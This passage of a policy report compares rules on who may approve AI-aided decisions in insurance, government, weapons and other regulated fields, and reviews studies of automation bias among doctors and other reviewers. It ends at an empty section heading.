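Arizona's wording has the further advantage of covering more than AI. Early drafts of the bill dealt with AI, but the final text, as the American Medical Association describes it, bars sole reliance on recommendations "from any other source". It therefore also covers a medical director who copies a nurse's recommendation, and insurers cannot avoid it by arguing that their software isn't AI. According to the Arizona House of Representatives summary, the director must also hold an active, unrestricted Arizona licence, so an insurer could not simply use a reviewer over whom the state's medical board has no power.

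These laws do not protect everyone with health insurance. Many large American employers pay their workers' medical costs themselves, and Becker's *Federal vs. state AI rules* notes that federal law usually exempts such plans from state insurance rules. Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public scheme for older people, follows federal rules, which also require a clinician to review refusals. The Trump administration has recommended that Congress override many state AI laws, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

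### Do insurers comply?

There is little evidence so far, and several of the 2026 laws have not taken effect. California's regulators can fine an insurer for each failure, and they must check compliance during their periodic inspections of health plans. In its *Instructions for Utilization Review Policies and Procedures Filings* (2026), the California Department of Insurance asks insurers to identify their medical director and describe how they comply. Such a filing shows that a procedure exists, but a doctor could still sign refusals without reading the files.

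KFF Health News refers to investigations by ProPublica and others into insurers that used algorithms to deny claims rapidly, apparently with little review. Common Dreams' *Advocates Call for End of Deadly Tactic Used by For-Profit Health Insurers* cites an American Medical Association survey in which only 16% of doctors who had discussed a case with an insurer's "peer" said the peer was often or always qualified. The true share may be higher, because those doctors were often arguing for their own patients and the association campaigns against prior authorisation. The survey also covered reviewers in general, not only those using AI. Even so, the result is poor for a system whose main protection is the reviewer's expertise.

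A trial in Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, shows how an expert can have the wrong incentives. A licensed clinician must make each refusal, but the companies that run the reviews are paid a share of the spending they prevent. A medical licence gives clinicians no protection against an employer that earns more when they refuse care. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reported complaints from doctors and patients about errors and red tape, while federal officials said prior authorisation can reduce fraud and contain costs. The complaints do not establish how many refusals were wrong.

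Washington will require insurers to report what percentage of their refusals AI aided. The regulator can learn from this where insurers use AI, but it will learn little about the reviewers. Suppose software recommends refusing 1,000 requests and reviewers overrule it 300 times. The figure would include only the 700 remaining refusals. The percentage would be higher if reviewers had overruled nothing, but it would also be higher if the insurer had used the software on more requests. The regulator could tell these apart by also asking for the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change, and the share of refusals that patients later overturn on appeal.

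### Canada scales the approver to the stakes

Canada's federal government sets its requirements by scoring each system rather than by reserving decisions for a profession. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board first issued in 2019, covers software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum, that determines who must approve the system, how much training staff need and whether a human must decide each case.

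| Impact level | Score | Who authorises the system | Training for staff | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | No special approval | None | Software may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | No special approval | Documentation on the system's design and functions | Software may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | The department's deputy head, its most senior civil servant | Documentation and completed courses | A human makes the final decision |
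| IV | 76–100% | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers | Documentation and recurring courses, with checks on completion | A human makes the final decision |

Suppose a department wants software to assess claims for a disability pension. A refusal can reduce someone's income for years, many applicants are vulnerable, and the software's reasoning is hard to explain. These answers give a raw score of 58%, which is Level III. The deputy head must authorise the system, and caseworkers must complete a course and make every final decision.

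The questionnaire also gives points for precautions, such as testing the data for bias and consulting outside experts. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points, the raw score falls by 15%. The pension software's score then becomes

58% × 0.85 = 49.3%

and the system drops to Level II. The deputy head no longer has to sign, caseworkers need only documentation, and the directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision. Yet losing the pension would do an applicant as much harm as before.

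The discount is defensible because it rewards departments for making errors less likely. But the directive uses the same discounted score to set both the deputy head's paperwork and the human's role in decisions. Good testing might justify less paperwork, while the need for a trained caseworker depends more on how badly a mistaken refusal would hurt someone. The Treasury Board could keep the discount but use the raw score to set the human's role. Departments must publish their assessments, so outsiders can at least see which systems the discount moved down a level.

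The directive is clearer than most rules about the purpose of training, which is to enable staff to review, explain and oversee the system's operation. It also requires a more senior person to authorise the system as the stakes rise, while leaving each individual case to someone who can read the file. Most of the American bills on military AI divide these decisions similarly.

### One American official can waive the safeguards

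In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI outside national security systems. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. These include many decisions on benefits and medical care. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely impact, monitor them, train the operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal.

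An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive any of these safeguards for a particular system, in coordination with other relevant officials. The officer must find in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must track its waivers and report them to the Office of Management and Budget.

The first of those grounds is easy to defend. If a hospital's old warning system has failed, patients may be safer with a new one that the agency has not fully tested. The "unacceptable impediment" ground is broader, and the officer who decides what qualifies is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. The memorandum shares this weakness with the Senate's plan to let the Pentagon's research chief approve weapons. In Canada, a more senior official must approve a more harmful system, but under M-25-21 the same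 official can waive safeguards for a clinic's scheduling tool and for software that ends disability payments, if both count as high-impact.

The memorandum requires operators of high-impact systems to be trained to interpret and act on the output and to manage its risks. The training must recur, and it should be specific to the product and how the agency uses it. This is a good standard, because a general AI course would not cover the missing faxes. However, the memorandum sets no syllabus or pass mark, and it does not require the operator to be a doctor, a caseworker or any other specialist in the decision. Other laws may set such requirements, as they do for doctors in federal hospitals.

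### Knowing the case and knowing the software

Supporters of the clinician rule have a good argument. Julie Willoughby, who sponsored Arizona's law, told Fox News that a refusal should come from "someone with the training and ethical duty to put patients first". A doctor can recognise that a patient is unusual, ask the clinic for a missing test, and understand what will happen if the insurer stops paying. Doctors can also lose their licences, which gives them a reason to decide carefully. A clerk could not get that knowledge or incentive from a short software course.

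It is less clear that a good doctor is also good at judging the software's advice. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute, told Andrews that judges have a lot of training in judging, but that there is little literature on how to improve their use of AI advice. Doctors may be in the same position. They are trained to weigh symptoms and test results, whose weaknesses they have studied for years, but a new program's weaknesses may be known only to its supplier. The professions also have an interest in who is allowed to sign. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored SB 1120, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024). That may help explain why the law deals more with licences than with training in software, though it doesn't make the law wrong.

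Which expertise matters more depends on where the errors come from. Suppose software wrongly recommends refusing 100 requests. The mistake is visible in 70 of the files, as with the stairs, but the other 30 look normal because the therapy notes were never added.

| Reviewer (invented figures) | Visible errors caught, of 70 | Missing-note errors caught, of 30 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Doctor who knows nothing about the software | 60 | 0 | 60 |
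| Clerk trained in the software's faults | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Doctor trained in the software's faults | 60 | 25 | 85 |

The untrained doctor does better than the trained clerk here, but if 70 of the errors had come from missing notes and 30 from visible mistakes, the clerk would probably have done better. Insurers could estimate the mix of errors by classifying the refusals that patients overturn on appeal, though this would miss patients who never appeal.

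There are some faults that neither kind of reviewer can fix. A caseworker who checks one file at a time can do little if the agency's method of calculation is unlawful, as it was in Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments. Someone has to be able to stop the whole system. The AI Act is supposed to give its overseers that power, while SB 1120 gives a clinician power over only the individual refusal.

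The AI Act comes closest to requiring expertise in both the system and the case, because Article 14 covers understanding the system and Article 26 requires competence for the job. But it doesn't specify what competence a benefits decision needs, and these duties do not yet apply. The GDPR guidelines require someone competent to change the decision, which suggests knowledge of the case, but they cover the software in less detail. Canada's directive and M-25-21 focus on knowledge of the system, while the American state laws focus on knowledge of the case. Several of those state laws make the insurer audit its software, but they do not clearly require the reviewer to see the results.

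California could close its gap without requiring doctors to have software expertise. It could require insurers to give reviewers the findings of their mandatory software performance reviews and to flag the affected cases. The doctor deciding on the broken hip would then see a warning that the file contains no therapy notes and that the software is unreliable without them. The doctor could probably resolve the remaining questions by calling the clinic.

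## What do other high-consequence regimes demand of those who authorise?

The EU AI Act requires overseers to be competent but does not define competence, and many American insurance laws require little more than a clinical licence. Regulators in some older fields are far more specific. They set out what a person must know before making a dangerous decision, how often that knowledge must be rechecked, and what can end the person's authority. Six such regimes cover nuclear weapons, reactors, armed policing, psychiatric detention, medicines and finance.

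### Whom the regimes cover

The American Personnel Reliability Program screens people who work with nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022) sets out the rules. The program covers the crews who would carry out a nuclear order but not the President, who alone can give one.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) individually licenses the people who work the controls of a nuclear reactor. The NRC's *Operators' Licenses* sets out the rules, known as Part 55. A senior operator's licence also allows the holder to direct other operators.

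British police run armed operations through three levels of command. Under the College of Policing's *Command*, a strategic firearms commander sets the objectives and any limits on tactics, a tactical commander plans and coordinates the response, and operational commanders lead groups of officers.

In England and Wales, detaining a patient under the Mental Health Act 1983 normally takes three people. Two doctors must recommend detention, and at least one must be officially approved as a specialist in mental disorder. An approved mental health professional, often a social worker and never a doctor, then decides whether to apply for detention.

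*Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires medicine manufacturers in the European Union to employ or contract a "Qualified Person". This person is responsible for ensuring that the manufacturer has made and checked each batch in line with the law and the product's marketing authorisation. The manufacturer can't release a batch without the Qualified Person's certificate.

British banks, insurers and other financial firms need approval for their most senior managers from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). Each manager also has a written statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business they answer for.

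| Regime | Entry | Test | Renewal | Grounds for removal | Scope | Personal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons staff (US) | Security investigation, medical and personnel records, interview | No standard exam; must show potential for technical proficiency | Continuous observation; reinvestigation every 5 years | Failure to meet the standards, including a certifying official's loss of confidence | A designated "critical" or "controlled" post | Removal goes on the permanent record; ordinary military and criminal law applies |
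| Reactor operators (US) | Training, supervised practice, medical examination | Written exam and operating test | Annual operating test; written exam in each cycle of up to 24 months; licence lasts 6 years | False statements, rule violations, hazardous conduct, drugs or alcohol | Named controls at one facility | Civil penalties; criminal penalties for wilful violations |
| Strategic firearms commanders (UK) | Online course with a 75% pass mark | Individual assessment in staged scenarios | Every 3 to 5 years | Accreditation runs out without reassessment | Objectives and limits of an armed operation | Overall responsibility for the operation; police misconduct rules |
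| Psychiatric detention (England and Wales) | Doctor with specialist experience; other professional with approved training | Assessed training for the non-medical role | Approval lasts 5 years | Loss of professional registration or failure to meet the conditions of approval | One patient, for a limited period | Only for bad faith or lack of reasonable care |
| Qualified Person (EU) | Degree in pharmacy or a related science, usually with 2 years' experience | No EU-wide exam | No EU-wide expiry; must keep training current | Failure in duties; national authorities may suspend during proceedings | Each batch | Disciplinary and other penalties under national law |
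| Senior managers in finance (UK) | Regulator judges the person fit and proper | No standard exam | Firm reviews fitness every year | Regulator withdraws approval or bans the person | Areas in the statement of responsibilities | Fines or a ban for failing to take reasonable steps; prison for a reckless decision that makes a bank fail |

In all six regimes, authority belongs to a named person for a defined job, and someone else can take it away. Most also require periodic reassessment. Standard exams are rarer, because several regimes rely on professional education or an official's judgement of the candidate.

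### Proving competence

Reactor operators face the most thorough entry test. Applicants must first complete their employer's training and carry out at least five significant control actions that change the reactor's power or the rate of its chain reaction. The written exam draws on 14 subjects, from the physics of fission to emergency procedures. The exam for senior operators adds seven more, including how to choose the right procedure in abnormal conditions.

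In the operating test, candidates walk through the plant and usually work in a simulator, where they must read instruments, respond to alarms and cooperate with the rest of the crew. A power company may write the exam, but the NRC must approve it. A candidate who fails can reapply after two months, after six months if they fail a second time, and after two years for each later failure.

The police test concentrates on judgement. The College of Policing's *Strategic firearms command course* lasts eight days, and serving strategic commanders assess each candidate individually in staged scenarios. This approach would suit officials who approve AI-enabled actions, since someone can know software well and still approve a bad file under pressure. An assessor could give a candidate ten strike files, hide a fault such as an out-of-date phone link in three of them, and see which the candidate approves.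 But outsiders can't judge how hard the police test is, because the College restricts the *National Police Firearms Training Curriculum (NPFTC)* to members of the police service.

Qualified Persons and approved mental health professionals gain more of their knowledge before they enter the role. The European Union's *Article 49* requires a Qualified Person to have a university qualification or a recognised equivalent. Approved mental health professionals are already social workers, nurses, occupational therapists or psychologists before they train for the role. This requirement resembles the American state laws that reserve insurance refusals for clinicians, except that mental health professionals must also pass a course on the particular decision they will make.

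The nuclear weapons program puts more weight on character. A certifying official, usually the unit's commander or someone the unit designates, personally interviews each candidate and judges their integrity, emotional stability and alertness. Candidates must also have a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". That requirement makes sense for a crew that must carry out lawful orders, but an equivalent rule for AI approvers would be a mistake, because an agency could use it to exclude sceptics, who may be the most likely to question the software.

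The program also screens people more strictly if they could do more damage. A post is "critical" if its holder has access to a weapon and technical knowledge of it, and "controlled" if the holder has only access. A police force could use a similar distinction for face matching. An inspector who can change the watchlist and the alert threshold can affect everyone who walks past the camera, so they should face stricter screening than an operator who judges one alert at a time.

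### Keeping competence current

The NRC requires power reactor operators to stay in practice after they pass their exam. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses*, they must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before they can work alone again. An agency could set a similar minimum for AI approvers, so that a commander who last reviewed a targeting file two years ago would not return to the job in the middle of a crisis.

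Reactor operators also have to practise rare emergencies. The standard requalification programme includes coolant leaks and losses of electrical power every year. At least every two years, it covers a failed nuclear instrument and a fault in an automatic system that affects the chain reaction. Operators therefore learn how the plant behaves when equipment they normally trust is wrong. An AI approver would need the same kind of practice with confident but mistaken recommendations, which may be too rare in daily work to learn from.

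The NRC also expects power companies to learn from experience. In the training method it endorses, a company analyses the job, sets objectives, teaches to them, tests the trainees, and then revises the course according to how they perform at work. An insurer using this method would add the missing therapy notes to its reviewers' course as soon as appeals revealed the problem.

Because a periodic test can't detect a drinking problem that starts a week later, the nuclear weapons program requires certifying officials to observe staff often, and requires staff to report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. Medical staff tell the certifying official about conditions and treatments that could impair performance. But people may hide a problem or avoid treatment if they think they'll lose their job for disclosing it. The manual reduces this risk by letting the official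 suspend someone from nuclear duties, initially for up to three months and for a year at most, without starting the process of removal.

Police commanders go much longer between checks. Their accreditation lasts three to five years, after which they take the College of Policing's three-day *Strategic firearms command re-accreditation course*, which includes another individual assessment. Much of what they learn, such as how to weigh a threat or set limits on a team, probably stays useful for that long, but knowledge of how a particular AI model fails would go out of date sooner.

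### Taking the authority away

AI rules tend to specify who may sign but not what would end that permission. The EU AI Act, for example, does not list any mistakes that would disqualify an overseer. Insurance doctors can lose their medical licences, but a medical board is unlikely to act against a doctor for agreeing with the software too often.

The NRC can revoke or suspend an operator's licence for a false statement in the application, a breach of the rules, illegal drug use, or any conduct it considers a hazard to safe operation. The European medicines directive lets national authorities suspend a Qualified Person as soon as they open proceedings against that person for failing to meet the role's obligations.

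The threshold for removal is lowest in the nuclear weapons program. Officials must remove anyone whose reliability the certifying official no longer trusts, even if that person has done nothing wrong. The certifying official must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a separate reviewing official then has another 15 working days to examine the decision. The Department of Defense reasonably puts safety first when in doubt, because one unreliable person with access to a nuclear weapon could do enormous harm, while a wrongly removed technician can do other work.

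It would be riskier to let a commander remove an AI approver on the same ground. Suppose an approver rejects 12 of the software's first 40 targets, and the commander, who wants more strikes, loses confidence in the approver and removes them. The next approver would learn to reject fewer. A better rule would let a commander suspend an approver at once for exhaustion, drunkenness or an obvious lapse, but someone outside the chain of command would have to review the approver's past decisions and agree to any permanent removal. The commander should also have to report how many targets the approver had rejected.

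### What a signature covers

A reactor operator's licence is valid only for the facility and controls it names. An operator who moves to another power company needs a new licence, although the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can waive the exams for someone with recent experience at a comparable plant. A licence for AI approvers could likewise name a system and a use, since a doctor who knows how an insurer's software handles hip fractures may know nothing about how it handles chemotherapy.

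Some regimes divide a decision among people with different knowledge. The strategic firearms commander can forbid a tactic without having to decide where each officer goes, while the tactical commander adapts the plan within those limits. In a psychiatric detention, the doctors assess the illness, and the approved mental health professional considers whether detention is the most appropriate way to provide care. That professional can decline to apply for detention even if both doctors recommend it, and their employer cannot order them to change that decision.

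The mental health professional must also interview the patient. This is unusual, because people on a target list or a watchlist have no chance to answer before someone approves the action against them. An interview is impossible before an air strike and would defeat the purpose of covert surveillance. But a benefits agency could easily telephone an applicant before signing a refusal that software recommended.

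A Qualified Person cannot watch every step of production. The European Commission's guidance on the role, *Certification by a Qualified Person and Batch Release* (2015), separates duties that the person must perform from duties that others may carry out. *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force* counts 21 duties in the second group, including checks on starting materials. The Qualified Person may rely on the manufacturer's quality system for these, but must have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded".

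This is a good standard for the target engagement authority in the invented air strike. That official had no time to repeat the analyst's work but could have insisted on recent evidence that analysts checked the age of phone links and that the software's rankings were still accurate.

The written statements used in finance address a different weakness in the air strike, which was that everyone could assume someone else had checked. If one officer's statement had included "confirms that the evidence linking a target to the enemy is current", the gap would have been visible before the campaign. A statement does not ensure that the officer does the check, but it prevents a later dispute about who was responsible for it.

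Personal liability varies widely. Financial regulators can fine a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. People who detain patients have more protection, because they are liable only if they acted in bad faith or without reasonable care, and a patient generally needs the High Court's permission to sue them. This protection makes it easier for them to decide on the merits, because both detaining and releasing a patient can end badly.

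### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Britain is loosening its regime for senior managers. Since 24 April 2026, a firm filling a post at short notice has had 12 weeks to apply for approval, and the candidate can do the job until the regulator decides. Previously the firm had to obtain approval within the 12 weeks. Chambers' *Financial services spotlight April SMCR reforms* (2026) adds that firms may now take up to six months to tell the regulator about changes to a statement of responsibilities, so the regulator's copy can be months out of date when something goes wrong.

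The Treasury plans to go further by reducing the number of roles that need a regulator's approval, according to Forvis Mazars' *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review*. It would also remove from statute the duty to recertify less senior staff every year, although regulators could keep a version of this in their own rules. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) notes that the government also proposed to remove the detailed statutory requirements for statements of responsibilities. The argument for these changes is cost, and a slow approval process can leave a bank without a head of risk. But the reforms weaken outside approval and the up-to-date record of who answers for what, the two features that would be most useful for AI.

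The NRC's new rules for advanced reactors, known as Part 53, took effect in April 2026. They follow a better principle by basing the type of operator licence on whether a plant relies on human action for safety. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains that a plant will no longer need individually licensed operators if its designers demonstrate that it meets the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit the effects of an accident. Such a plant can use "generally licensed" operators instead. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operator licensing* keeps individual licences for plants that do depend on human action.

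Regulators could apply this principle to AI. Suppose a supplier admits that 5% of its software's recommendations are wrong, but promises that human review will reduce this to 0.5%. Reviewers would have to catch nine errors in ten, so the supplier or the agency should have to test whether they do before the supplier can count human review as a safeguard. If the supplier instead claims that the software alone has an error rate of 0.5%, it should have to prove that without reviewers.

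The NRC has so far changed little in the older Part 55, but in June 2026 it proposed replacing many of its prescriptive rules on security and fitness for duty with performance-based ones (NRC, 2026). The fitness-for-duty rules govern operators' drug and alcohol tests.

The Mental Health Act 2025 became law on 18 December 2025, according to Mental Health Law Online's *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025*. It makes detention harder to justify. Kennedys' *The UK Mental Health Act 2025* describes a new test that requires decision-makers to consider the nature, degree and likelihood of serious harm to the patient or someone else. Local Government Lawyer's *The Mental Health Act 2025* reports that approval for the first period of detention for treatment will last three months instead of six, and that tribunals will review cases earlier and more often. Camden Council's *Mental Health Act 2025* tells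 staff to keep following the 1983 Act for now because the council does not expect substantial changes before 2027.

Short expiry dates would be valuable for standing authorisations of AI, because a commander who allows automatic fire "until further notice" may never reconsider that decision. If the authorisation expires after six hours, the commander must reconsider it then.

The other three regimes have changed less. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025) still cited the same nuclear weapons manual in September 2025, and the College of Policing's guidance still had three levels of firearms command in July 2026. The European Parliament (2024) has backed a new directive to replace the 2001 medicines law.

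### Do these requirements reduce errors?

Neither the nuclear weapons manual nor Part 55 cites evidence that its requirements prevent errors. Good evidence is hard to get because regulators usually impose a requirement on everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group. American reactors, for example, had far fewer unplanned shutdowns in the 2000s than in the early 1980s. Operator training had improved, but so had equipment, maintenance and procedures, and their effects are difficult to separate.

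The figures that regulators collect often measure activity. Each year, the armed services must report how many people the nuclear weapons program certified and how many it removed. A high number of removals could mean that officials are vigilant or that they chose badly. In finance, the FCA (2026) reported that it had decided 99.7% of applications from senior managers within the three-month deadline. That speed is useful to firms, but the figure does not show whether the FCA approved the right people. Most firms that the PRA surveyed in 2020 said that the regime had improved behaviour, but they had an obvious incentive to give their regulator a favourable answer.

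The Air Force's experience shows how such a regime can fail. Missile officers, whose posts require certification under the reliability program, cheated on their proficiency tests. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Deterrence Medal Approved*, their command had to reform its assessment standards afterwards. The magazine's *This Time It Will Work* quotes a member of Congress who counted 24 reports in nine years on problems in the nuclear forces, and an official who blamed the failure of earlier reforms on a "checking the box" mentality.

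The program, which covered 12,000 airmen in 2012, also took up nearly 38,000 hours of work at their bases, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked*. Major General Garrett Harencak called it "overly bureaucratic" in the same magazine's *A Healthy Crew*. The Air Force later made the extra requirements that individual bases had added unnecessary, and the current manual forbids them. An agency that licenses AI approvers could easily make the same mistake of adding too many requirements, because adding another course after each scandal is easier than checking whether the last one worked.

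The requirements may still be useful. A reactor operator who has never seen a coolant leak in a simulator would probably respond worse to a real one. But the evidence is stronger in some fields than in others because some decisions are easier to check afterwards, and this is also true of decisions involving AI. A laboratory can retest a stored sample of a medicine to find out whether the Qualified Person certified a bad batch, but nobody can find out what a detained patient would have done at home. Agencies could therefore measure the quality of approvals fairly well when they are based on face matches, where a person's identity is soon clear, and much less well when they are based on predictions that someone will commit a crime, especially if the approved action prevents it.

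### Models change faster than reactors

Reactor operators can rely on old knowledge because the plant changes slowly. A typical American power reactor gets new fuel every 18 to 24 months. If applicants do their required practice on a simulator, the simulator must replicate the reactor's most recent load of fuel. The employer must also ensure that licensed operators know about changes to the plant's design and procedures.

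An AI supplier may update a model every month, so an approver tested every 24 months could work with two dozen versions between tests. Each update may remove some faults and introduce others, so experience with the old version could be harmful. If an approver had learned that the software was unreliable at night, and the supplier fixed this but made it worse in rain, the approver would still be suspicious of it at night but not in rain.

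One answer is to change the software less often. Medicine manufacturers must control changes to their processes, and the European Commission consulted in July 2025 on a draft annex about AI in their factories. The draft would keep generative models and models that continue to learn during use out of critical applications. An army or a welfare agency could similarly freeze a model for six months, allowing only urgent repairs. The drawback is that approvers would keep working with known faults, which an enemy could learn to exploit in war.

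Alternatively, each significant update could trigger a short test. Suppose the agency runs the old and new versions on 2,000 past cases and their recommendations differ in 140, or 7%. Before using the new version, approvers could study 20 of those 140 cases and decide another 20 without help. The agency would have to set the threshold for a significant update in advance, for example at 2% of recommendations changed, because a supplier would be tempted to call every update minor. When the Pentagon repeats its senior review of an autonomous weapon after a significant update, it could retest the weapon's commanders at the same time.

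### One signature for many cases

A Qualified Person can certify 100,000 tablets with one signature because the factory made them all the same way. If a sample passes the tests, the rest are probably fine too. AI recommendations may come from the same software, but the cases differ. A target list may include both an enemy officer's house and the home of a family who bought a second-hand phone.

Suppose software proposes 400 houses as targets and 20 of them are wrong. An approver who checks a random sample of 20 has about a 65% chance of finding at least one error. Finding one is a useful warning about the whole list, but if the approver removes only the errors in the sample, an average of 19 wrong targets will remain. Sampling can therefore help an official decide whether to keep using the system, but it cannot justify approving 400 individual strikes.

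In psychiatric detention, by contrast, three professionals consider one patient. If each spends three hours on the case, a detention takes nine hours of work. At that rate, the 1,000 attacks on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran would have required 9,000 hours, or 1,125 people working eight-hour shifts. No army is likely to provide that many. A force that wants to review its targets as carefully has to attack fewer of them or reserve that scrutiny for the riskiest ones.

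### Approving without knowing the machine's reasons

Reactor operators study physics because it helps them explain what they see. If pressure falls while the temperature stays high, an operator can infer a leak. An AI approver may have no comparable way to explain a model's score. A model can combine thousands of weak signals into a score of 0.91, and even its developers may be unable to explain why the score was not 0.6. Passing an exam on how neural networks work would not enable the approver to explain it either.

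The other regimes suggest two ways to make a sound decision anyway. The first is to use separate evidence. The approved mental health professional gets this from the interview, and so does not need to reproduce the doctors' diagnosis. Similarly, the target engagement authority could ignore the score and ask who owns the phones, who has entered the house this week, and who supplied that information. This works when the facts that would justify the action are available from a source other than the model.

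The Qualified Person relies on a process that other people have tested. An approver could do the same if the agency had tested the software on enough similar cases and knew how often it was wrong. But similarity is harder to judge here than in a factory, which measures temperature, purity and weight and can stop the line when they leave the permitted range. An agency may not know which features of a house, a face or a patient make the model fail, so it can't always tell when a new case falls outside the range it tested.

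Predictions are the hardest case for both methods. If software flags a man as likely to commit a violent crime next year, the approver has no present fact to check, and a decent test of the software would take a year or more, by which time the supplier may have replaced it. Even an approver who did well in their exams should not be able to authorise anything severe or irreversible based on such a score.

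## Do approvers catch AI errors, and does training help?

Most rules on approvers assume that a person who reviews an AI recommendation will notice if it is wrong. Researchers test this by giving people a mix of right and wrong recommendations and recording which ones they accept. People may accept wrong recommendations, which is automation bias, or reject right ones, which psychologists call algorithm aversion if the cause is distrust of the machine. Researchers also measure how accurate the person and the machine are together, which can be better or worse than either alone.

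These outcomes have to be measured separately, because an approver can catch most errors and still make things worse overall. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. An approver rejects 35 of the wrong ones, but also 95 of the 950 right ones. The approver has caught 70% of the errors, yet 110 decisions are now wrong instead of 50. If the recommendations are for air strikes, avoiding 35 mistaken attacks may well be worth missing 95 real targets. If they are for urgent surgery, the approver is probably doing harm by refusing 95 patients operations they need.

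### Risk scores and aircraft

In an influential early experiment in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people online to predict whether criminal defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again before trial, and showed some of them an algorithm's risk score. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. They were also poor at judging the algorithm's accuracy, and the score tended to raise their estimates of risk for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. The participants weren't judges, who might have behaved differently. Gaube and colleagues cite this work as evidence that human oversight can introduce errors and biases of its own.

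In 2022 Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies can make flawed software look safe. Green argues that agencies should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt the software.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this question using a security task. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide, within seven or ten seconds, whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. Participants then received a suggestion from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. They described the algorithm or analyst to participants as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

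How often people changed their answers after AI advice varied with their background in AI. Those with the least background changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their understanding. If they are right, a short AI course could make a complete novice more likely to defer to AI advice.

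The curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Few participants were at the expert end, with only 25 answering both quiz questions about AI correctly.

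### Doctors with AI advice

Much of the recent evidence on professionals comes from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They then saw an AI system's answers with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

When physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases and failed to do so in the other 61 (36%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%).

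The sources had a large effect, although the number of cases was small. When physicians thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, they abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they thought none did. The satellite image in the invented air strike could mislead a commander in the same way, because it appears to support the recommendation.

Physicians with the AI may still have done worse than the AI would have done alone. Chanda and colleagues' figures imply that the AI correctly answered 168 (87.5%) of the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the sources. The comparison is rough because the physicians' 82.6% accuracy with the AI covers a larger set of questions.

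Other trials had similar results. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later randomised trials in which AI improved doctors' performance, but doctors with AI did not reliably outperform AI alone.

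It is therefore hard to justify having an approver by claiming that a person and a machine together are always more accurate. An approver may still be worth having if they catch the errors that would do the most damage. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* offers some support for this. It reports a randomised trial with general cardiologists in which 6.5% of the AI's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (invented facts). Cardiologists who worked with the AI usually spotted these and made fewer errors overall. However, the hallucinations were often described as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex.

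AI advice can also leave specialists slightly worse off. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed their verdict to match the AI 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and introducing one in 38. The resulting bias rate is about 7% of all 560 assessments. Because that total includes assessments where the AI was right, the pathologists must have yielded to wrong advice at a higher rate. Under time pressure, they did not yield more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth.

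Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors than inexperienced ones, but can still miss most of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The first ten AI suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions came from the experimenters, not a real product, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice.

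### Cadets, face matchers and caseworkers

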